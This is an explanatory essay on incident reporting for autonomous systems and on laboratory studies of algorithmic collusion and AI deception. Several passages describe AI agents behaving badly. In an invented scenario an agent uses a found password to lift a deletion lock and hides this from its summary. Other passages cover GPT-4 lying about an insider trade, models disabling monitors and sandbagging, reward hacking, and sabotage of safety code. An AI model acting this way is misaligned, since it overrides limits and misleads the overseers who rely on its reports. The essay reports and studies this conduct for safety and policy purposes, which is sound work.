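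A *kill switch* cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Knight's losses are the best argument for one, and a CFTC consultation on automated trading discussed it alongside pauses and maximum order sizes. But interrupting a system partway through linked actions can leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. In May 2018, Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares simultaneously for a client. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected and resent part of it without the matching sale, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

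### Programs that do not learn

The Waddell & Reed, Knight and Citigroup programs at the centre of these three failures followed fixed rules that people had written, and did not change their behaviour with experience. Nobody outside the fast traders' firms knows exactly how their programs worked in 2010.

This considerably limits the comparison with general agents. None of the three programs could have discovered a strategy that its designers hadn't thought of, or learned to behave well under inspection. Engineers could find the cause by reading the code and be certain that a repair would hold. Deleting Power Peg removed it from Knight's system for good, whereas Waymo couldn't be sure that an update had removed a behavior from its cars. The failures still provide evidence about speed, human monitoring, and programs that are safe alone but dangerous together, because these problems don't depend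 on whether a program learns.

Learning could make interaction failures worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms rely on similar AI models, they may take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress, and then act to make stress more likely. The 2010 programs could not have had this kind of objective failure, since Waddell & Reed's program gained nothing from the crash it helped to cause. Laboratory experiments have tested whether learning programs collude, but regulators would have trouble detecting collusion in a real market. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked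 much of the data they would need.

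## Which failures get reported, and to whom

Outside financial markets, regulators and researchers usually learn that an autonomous system has failed only if someone reports it. So what they can learn from early deployments depends heavily on reporting rules, most of which apply only after something has visibly gone wrong.

### How the rules differ

| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can read it | Near misses |
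|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes (US) | A crash with the automated system on | 5 days if serious, otherwise the middle of the next month | Anyone, apart from redacted parts | Excluded |
| Medical devices (US) | A death or serious injury the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Anyone, apart from redacted parts | Malfunctions only |
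| Trading venues (US) | Disruption of an important system, a breach of rules or an intrusion | At once, with written details within 24 hours; quarterly for some minor events | The SEC, and sometimes the venue's members | Mostly excluded |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Anything a pilot or other aviation worker thinks unsafe | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Anyone, without names | Included |
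| The most powerful general-purpose models (EU) | Serious harm | Without undue delay | Regulators | Excluded |
| Frontier models (California) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State officials; the public gets a yearly summary | Mostly excluded |

Companies report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and researchers use these reports. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a robotaxi crash leads to a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Most lesser crashes go into monthly reports. Since June 2025, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hit its robotaxi and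 did less than $1,000 of damage, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

A company's reporting deadline runs from the moment it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, so it can't delay a report to finish checking the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The main gap in the order is its definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus, enter a closed freeway lane or block an ambulance, and the order requires no report if nothing is hit. Makers must separately report safety defects, but usually only after deciding that a defect exists. To learn of other incidents, NHTSA relies partly on complaints and the press.

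The medical rule covers some near misses, because it includes dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody, but somebody has to recognise the malfunction before it can be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites an estimate that device makers file 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database. The makers depend on hospitals to tell them what happened, and a nurse who never learns that software missed a case cannot report it.

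In trading, a 2014 rule called Regulation SCI requires US exchanges and some other important venues to tell the SEC immediately about serious system failures. It doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have required a report from Knight. This gap matters less than it would in other fields, because a broker's large mistake shows up in the exchange's records and often in the price.

Aviation has a confidential channel as well as compulsory accident reports. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers have been able to report close calls and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim count over two million reports,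 some with information that no other source had.

### The new rules for general-purpose AI

*General-purpose AI* models can do many kinds of task, and include the models inside general agents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents. Its Article 73 sets stricter deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but an amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under both rules, an incident is serious only if it causes harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

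California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers *frontier models*, the most powerful AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident that developers must report. Three involve actual harm: tampering with a model, a catastrophe, and a loss of control that injures somebody. The fourth is a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, which developers must report only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

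Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with other officials. The reports are exempt from public-records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

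The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an early test of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, and the state decided that it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. A month later, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that "could" get past another company's security and expose confidential information, so the law would cover some near misses.

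### Who noticed, and how regulators found out

| Failure | Who had evidence early | How it reached regulators or the public |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's school-bus violations | Waymo's monitoring | News reports, then a school district that documented violations with cameras on its buses |
| The Cruise dragging | Cruise employees, within hours | A video shown to officials; the first written reports to NHTSA left the dragging out |
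| Epic's sepsis model | Researchers at the University of Michigan | Their published study |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | An OpenAI team, which saw early signs in May | OpenAI's own announcement |

In three of the four cases, the company had evidence before any regulator did. No compulsory report gave the first full account of any case. The Cruise case came closest, but the company's first reports were incomplete.

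The four cases all became famous, so they can't show how often companies keep failures to themselves. They do show the value of records that the operator doesn't control. Austin's bus cameras let the school district count violations without Waymo's help, and Michigan's patient records let researchers test Epic's claims. A business that uses a general agent may have similar evidence in its own server logs, if it keeps and reads them.

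### One company's failure as everyone's problem

A complete report does little good if other companies ignore it. In Issues in Science and Technology, Bauranov proposes that Congress let NHTSA issue safety directives that bind every robotaxi operator. When one company's cars showed a hazardous behaviour, NHTSA would describe it and set a deadline for every operator to test for it, correct it and demonstrate the correction in its own fleet. NHTSA's recall power currently covers vehicles of the same design, which works for a faulty ignition switch but not when differently built robotaxis make the same mistake.

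Bauranov uses aviation as a model. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France jet, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots held the plane in a stall until it crashed into the Atlantic. Afterward, Airbus replaced the sensors on two whole families of aircraft, other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions, and regulators required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls.

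He compares his directives to the FAA's airworthiness directives, but the comparison is loose. An airworthiness directive normally covers products that share a design, such as one model of engine, and specifies what the owner must do. A power to bind every company, whatever design it uses, would be much broader.

Companies' software differs too much for one repair to suit them all, so Bauranov would have NHTSA regulate what the car does and leave the code to its maker. This is a good answer, but a lot depends on how the directive is worded. A directive about trapped pedestrians might not have covered the Waymo that pushed a metal barrier along, and a ban on moving after any collision would leave cars stopped in fast traffic. The most useful directive would probably have required a car to check, before moving, whether anything was caught on it.

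Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle to public reports than to directives. The Standing General Order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details a competitor would most need in order to learn from the crash. Bauranov notes that Tesla's accounts in the public database are redacted. A directive could avoid this problem because NHTSA can read the confidential account and publish only a description of the car's behaviour.

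Bauranov also wants companies to report emergency braking, sensor failures and interventions by remote staff. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejected near-miss reports because they would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on the current reports, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

The extra work would depend on what a near-miss report had to contain. NHTSA expects about 5,425 robotaxi crash reports a year, each taking two hours. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If robotaxis had 300 near misses per crash and each needed a two-hour report, companies would need about 1,600 full-time employees to write them. But robotaxis already record hard braking and requests for help. Reporting a monthly count of such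 events, with written accounts of only the most serious, would take far less work.

Another weakness is that the proposal addresses failures that spread between companies, while one company, Waymo, provides more than 95 percent of US robotaxi rides. Waymo knew about its cars' school-bus and closed-lane violations and still failed to stop them. A directive would have added a deadline and required proof, but it would not have made the problem easier to fix. The case for the proposal will be stronger once several large fleets are on the road.

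NHTSA's parent department has so far relied on persuasion. In July 2026 it urged all developers of autonomous vehicles to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The request was as broad as one of Bauranov's directives, but developers could ignore it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on safety requirements for how the vehicles behave. NHTSA would have to use any new power with a smaller staff, since it lost a quarter of its employees in 2025.

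### Which features carry over to general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, to find out what might work for general-purpose AI. They describe each system by seven choices:

1. whether its goal is learning or accountability
2. who sends reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
4. how far a danger must have developed before anyone reports it
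5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. who knows the reporter's identity
7. what the recipient does next

The first choice in designing a reporting system is whether it is for learning or accountability, and this affects most of the other choices. People share more about their mistakes if they don't expect punishment, so a system for learning needs confidentiality and usually works better if a regulator doesn't run it. A system for accountability needs names, compulsory reports and penalties. Wei and Heim found few systems that combined the two goals and suggest that AI may need a separate system for each.

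The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the conflict. OpenAI disclosed the episode even though SB 53 did not require it to. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may be justified, but it could also lead other developers to disclose less. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be used in lawsuits.

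The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), often proposed as a model for AI, has been hard to copy. When US railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to recruit too, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions to help run a programme, as unions do for some of aviation's other voluntary schemes.

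A confidential channel for AI would also receive less informative reports than aviation's does. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway knows what happened and can often explain why. Someone who uses a general agent may see only its final answer, while the developer holds the record of its actions. Wei and Heim's advice to collect reports from many kinds of people is therefore important. They give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government agencies contribute because no single group sees the whole path from the field to the patient.

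Clear definitions of what must be reported would work well for AI too, and the evidence for them is unusually good. Some US states required companies to report stolen data but exempted encrypted data. Companies failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A similar loophole could easily arise if an AI law required reports only of a "loss of control" and let developers decide what that meant.

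NHTSA's broad definition of notice would also be useful for AI. California's 15-day reporting period runs from the discovery of an incident, but one team at a large company can discover a problem long before the company's leaders hear of it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Under a rule like NHTSA's, information from any internal source would start the reporting period. Companies could send a short first report and add the cause later, as both NHTSA's order and Article 73 allow.

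### A near miss that nobody has to report

An invented example shows how these rules would treat an AI agent that almost does serious damage. A company that supplies medicines to hospitals asks an agent to cut its data storage costs. Old delivery records take up a lot of space, but they are locked against deletion because the company would need them to trace a contaminated batch. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file, removes the lock and schedules the records for deletion at midnight. In its summary, it reports the savings but not that it removed the lock. At 11:40 p.m., a technician working on something else notices the scheduled deletion and cancels it.

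In this episode, the agent got around a rule meant to stop it, which is an override failure, and then concealed what it had done. The rules for cars, medical devices, trading and aviation don't apply to this case, so the table uses hypothetical versions that a regulator has adapted for AI agents. The last two rows use the real rules.

| Rule | What happens to the near miss |
|---|---|
| Standing General Order | It vanishes at once, because the agent damaged nothing |
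| Medical devices | It vanishes unless somebody sees that a repeat could injure patients, and tells the developer |
| Trading venues | The company probably has to report it as an intrusion, if the rule covers companies of this kind, but other users of the agent may never hear of it |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The technician can report it that night, but no developer has to respond |
| EU AI Act | It vanishes because it led to no serious harm |
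| California's SB 53 | It vanishes because the agent evaded a customer's safeguards, not its developer's, and came nowhere near a catastrophe |

OpenAI's proposed amendment probably wouldn't cover this case either, because the amendment concerns models in training or testing and the exposure of another company's confidential information. This agent was already in use, and it nearly destroyed its own user's records.

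The technician is the person most likely to report the failure, but her report would be incomplete because she saw only a scheduled deletion, which looks like an ordinary configuration mistake. The evidence that the agent used somebody else's password is in its activity log, which the developer may have but has no reason to read. An investigator would need both the report and the log to recognise the failure.

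A voluntary channel could still give early warning even if few people used it. Suppose that agents have 300 near misses of this kind for every failure that does serious harm, and that each near miss independently has a 1 percent chance of being reported. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If people report only one in 1,000, the chance drops to 26 percent. Whoever receives the report would then have to pick it out from many complaints about ordinary software faults.

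## Laboratory experiments on collusion, concealment and transfer between tasks

Even a complete report of a failure seldom shows what goal the system was pursuing, or what it would have done if one circumstance had been different. Waymo had its cars' sensor records of the closed-lane entries in May 2026, but it still gave NHTSA two possible causes and didn't say whether one or both were responsible. In a laboratory, researchers can choose a system's goal, change one condition at a time and repeat the same situation many times. But they have to invent the system's surroundings, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

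### How pricing programs learn to collude

The programs at the centre of the Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure followed fixed rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and each uses a program that learns its own rules for setting prices. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Each program's only objective was its own firm's profit.

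Each program chooses among 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price to just above what a monopolist would charge. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every combination of situation and price, it stores a number, *Q*, which estimates the total profit it will earn from then on if it charges that price now. That makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period, the program corrects one of them:

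new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation)

The profit is the firm's margin multiplied by the quantity it sells. In the main experiment, *α*, which sets how fast new experience replaces old, was 0.15, and *δ*, the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's, was 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 6.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the best entry for the new situation is 6.20. The new evidence is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the entry rises to about 6.03. Computer scientists call this method *Q-learning*.

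A program that always charged the price with the highest entry would learn little about the other prices. The programs therefore choose at random at first, then less and less often. After 500,000 periods, they still choose randomly about one time in seven. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

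The programs in the main experiment reached 85 percent on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit. With other settings for learning speed and experimentation, they reached between 70 and 90 percent.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program retaliated by cutting its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

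Some invented figures show why retaliation keeps prices high. Two firms each earn 0.30 per period. One undercuts the other and earns 0.35 once, but the price war that follows reduces its profit to 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.29 before prices recover. It has gained 0.05. At a *δ* of 0.95, the later losses are worth

0.95 × 0.06 + 0.95² × 0.04 + 0.95³ × 0.02 + 0.95⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.12

so undercutting doesn't pay. At a *δ* of 0.35, the same losses are worth less than 0.03, and undercutting pays.

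The programs behaved much as this reasoning predicts. At a *δ* of 0.35 they reached only 16 percent on the profit scale. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, profits were again close to competitive. These results are better evidence of what the programs had learned than any record of prices could be. Collusion weakened with more firms but persisted, with profits at 64 percent on the scale for three firms and 56 percent for four.

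This is an interaction failure, because each program does what its owner wants but the two together harm customers. Neither is instructed to collude, and an inspector who tested one alone would find a program that maximises profit.

### How long the learning takes

The main objection to these results is that the programs learn too slowly. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in Management Science, argues that Q-learning programs learn to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

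The paper also objects that the rivals must all use the same algorithm with the same settings, starting at the same moment, even though a firm could earn more with a different pricing rule. Competitors would probably need a cartel agreement before they could synchronise their software that closely.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the speed of learning is an open question, but they point out that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train their programs in simulations before using them. To test this, they gave new partners to programs that had already learned to collude. The profit gain fell at once from 85 to about 20 percent, so little of the collusion carried over. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A program trained in simulation might therefore not collude on its first day in a real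 market, but it could learn to do so much sooner than an untrained program.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) weakens the objection that these results are an accident of one simulated market. In its simulations, demand rose and fell, which makes undercutting more tempting in a boom. Q-learning sellers reproduced the price cycles that economic theory predicts for colluding firms under those conditions.

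### Two kinds of collusion among AI traders

Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where a period can last a thousandth of a second. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning traders into a simulated market. In each period, both traders know the true value of an asset and decide how much of it to buy or sell. A market maker sees the combined total of their orders and some random orders, then sets the price. If both traders buy heavily, the price rises towards the true value and leaves them little profit. If both hold back, they earn more, but each could earn even more by buying extra at the other's expense.

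When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the two trading programs gained about 75 percent of the difference between competitive and cartel profits, which put their profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. Both traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved moderately. After a large price move, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which punished whoever had caused it. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

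The programs learn this pattern on their own. While both still trade mostly at random, aggressive trades earn the most, so both programs come to favour them. Once both trade aggressively all the time, profits shrink and the programs' estimates of the value of aggressive trading fall. Eventually cautious trading has the higher estimated value after a moderate price move. Cautious trades keep price moves moderate, so the programs keep trading cautiously. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimated value, so the programs switch to it, and this serves as the punishment.

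When there was a lot of random trading, the traders again earned more than competitive profits, but neither reacted when Dou and colleagues forced the other to trade aggressively. This time the cause was a mistake in learning. Suppose a bold trade earns 2 on average and a cautious one always earns 1, but luck adds 10 to the bold trade or subtracts 10 from it. A program that tries the bold trade once and loses 8 rates it very low and goes back to cautious trades, so the rating is never corrected. A program that earns 12 keeps trading boldly, and its rating gradually falls to a realistic 2. Because only the errors caused by bad luck last, the programs end up too cautious. A single trader would earn less by making this mistake, but when both make it, both earn more.

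Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative, and somebody who saw only profits and prices could easily confuse them. Yet a remedy for one may not work on the other. Hiding past prices from the programs stopped the first, but it would presumably not stop the second, in which the programs hardly use past prices. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) similarly argues that regulators may struggle to distinguish sellers who price naively from those who manipulate the market, so they would have to regulate both.

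Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. The point about the word is fair, and it matters in court because competition law mostly concerns agreements. But whatever the behaviour is called, the traders' extra profits in the simulation came from other investors.

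The simulation hasn't yet been shown to reflect real markets. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which is between six hours and 19 months at a thousand periods a second. The basic conditions of the simulated market stayed the same throughout. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading software in simulated markets, which would shorten the learning in live trading. But they didn't test whether their trading programs would still collude after a change of partner, which nearly eliminated collusion between Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

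### German fuel stations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public body in real time, so both researchers and the stations' own software can track prices across competing stations.

No public record shows which stations bought the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They looked at how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals, to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in summer 2017. Clark and Ershov, who both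 worked on the study, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same main title.

Stations that adopted the software might differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office may help all its stations buy software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, and the increase came from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Margins in those markets were almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did.

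Collusion would produce this pattern. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose rivals still set prices by hand. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported in an early draft that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which would fit a slow learning process. Adopters also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

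The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The 2021 draft, which used three measures instead of four, classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9 percent on average. Its estimate for two-station markets was 38 percent, close to the later one. Prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or two euros on a 50-litre tank.

The study also can't show what the programs had learned, because nobody outside the companies knows which software each station used. If neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier, the supplier's software might have coordinated their prices directly. A simple rule to match every price cut immediately, which involves no learning, could also discourage rivals from cutting prices. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company behaved illegally. They propose that authorities take a census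 of pricing software and test suspect programs in simulated markets, applying the laboratory method to the programs that stations use.

### Agents that hide what they did

The robotaxi and trading investigations found no clear case of a system hiding its actions. Those systems kept automatic logs and had few ways to mislead anyone. A general agent has many more ways to mislead, because it usually describes its own work in words, and its user may read only that description.

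*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment on concealment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a fictional company's share portfolio in a simulated case of insider trading. GPT-4 received messages saying that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and then a tip about an unannounced merger. It had information that the company's management disapproved of insider trading.

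GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of runs. When it then reported to its manager, it nearly always gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends, though nobody had told it to lie. In its private reasoning space, it often wrote that it should not reveal the tip. Incident records usually lack this kind of evidence about motive. Scheurer and colleagues could also vary the conditions, and found that the model misbehaved less when they reduced the pressure.

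GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment used a single story, which the researchers had designed to tempt it. It showed that such deception was possible but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) tested six models in a wider range of situations. Five schemed in at least one, for example by disabling a monitor or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent. After scheming, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions. In many of the tests, though, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which few employers would do.

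In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions included withholding or distorting information the user needed. Across 26 kinds of test, the frequency of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

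Schoen and colleagues couldn't rule out that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from the trained models recognising the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody was probably evaluating them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it.

If a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4 percent of the situations it doesn't identify as tests, the measured rate would be 0.4 percent. In real work, the rate would be 4 percent, ten times as high, if the model never mistook that work for a test. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4 percent more precisely. To estimate the rate in real work, the researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from its work, or records of the work itself.

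### Safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

A robotaxi company can test its cars where they will drive, but nobody can test a general agent on every task users will give it. Its makers have to hope that safe behaviour learned on some tasks will carry over to others. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behaviour carries over less well than skill, partly because of the nature of safety itself.

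Suppose a drone delivers to two addresses a few metres apart, and a no-fly zone lies between its starting point and both addresses. It would fly almost the same route to both if it ignored the zone, but to avoid the zone it may have to pass on the left for one address and on the right for the other. A small change in the task then requires a large change in safe behaviour, so practice on the first delivery does little to prepare the drone for the second.

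Mathematicians measure this sensitivity with a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. Here the input is a description of the task and the output is the best way to control the system. A high constant generally makes a function harder to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues analysed simple systems in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the agent's action and a disturbance. A safe controller had to do as well as possible under the worst disturbance. Under certain conditions, they proved that

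Lip(safe) ≥ *c* × Lip(unsafe), where *c* = *a*³ / (‖*A*‖ × (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖))

‖*A*‖ measures how strongly the present state carries over into the next one, ‖*B*‖ measures how strongly actions affect the system, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ is larger when actions are penalized less. The factor *a*, which is at most 1, measures the extent to which the extremes of these quantities coincide.

If *a*, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ are all 1, *c* is 1 / (6‖*A*‖). When ‖*A*‖ is 0.01, the safe controller is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.25, *c* is 0.67, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. In numerical trials, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

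Slutzky and colleagues then trained each agent to imitate one of two teachers, one that did the task safely and one that did it without regard to safety. The table gives the average difference between the agent's behaviour and its teacher's. The scales differ between settings, so only figures within the same setting are comparable.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
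|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematical system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Simple mathematical system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated drone | Safe, avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-records setting is closest to the work of a general agent. A small language model from Meta, with about a billion parameters, learned to copy OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at tasks such as creating an account in a simulated web browser. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had instructions such as warning the user about an invalid email address and not saving personal information without telling them. On new tasks, error rose by 57 percent for the agent trained on the safe version, but only 7 percent for the agent trained on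 the unsafe version. Their errors had been nearly equal on the training tasks, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the difference.

No one has proven that the same gap exists in the large models that companies deploy. The agents learned only by imitation, while companies also train models through trial and error. The error measures how far an agent departs from its teacher's behaviour, which it can do without doing anything dangerous. The drone with the unsafe teacher also did much worse on new destinations, so skill doesn't carry over perfectly either.

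### Bad conduct that spreads to other tasks

Misconduct learned in one task can carry over to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, it gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate for the trained model was about 6 percent.

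In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had requested the code for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no harmful answers to the other questions, so the code evidently did not cause them by itself. The model seems to have learned something more general from the first set of examples, roughly that it was an assistant that harms its users.

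An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the way companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training programme that could be cheated in these ways. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

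Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This fits what Slutzky and colleagues found about safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. As in the experiment with the security class, the result depended on what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

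Bad conduct spreads between tasks but safe conduct doesn't, perhaps because the experiments measure different things. Safe work depends on details that change with the task, such as which email address is invalid or which area a drone must avoid. A general willingness to harm the user doesn't depend on such details. If so, a well-meaning agent could still be unsafe at an unfamiliar task because it doesn't know what precautions the task requires.

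The experiments don't show how often commercial training has this effect by accident, because Betley and colleagues used only bad examples, and Anthropic's researchers told their model how to cheat and chose tasks where it could. The damage may be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred good examples restored a model's normal behaviour. But developers have to notice the problem first, and Anthropic's model looked well behaved in chats.

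### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another without further training. Sumer Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, 2026). Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

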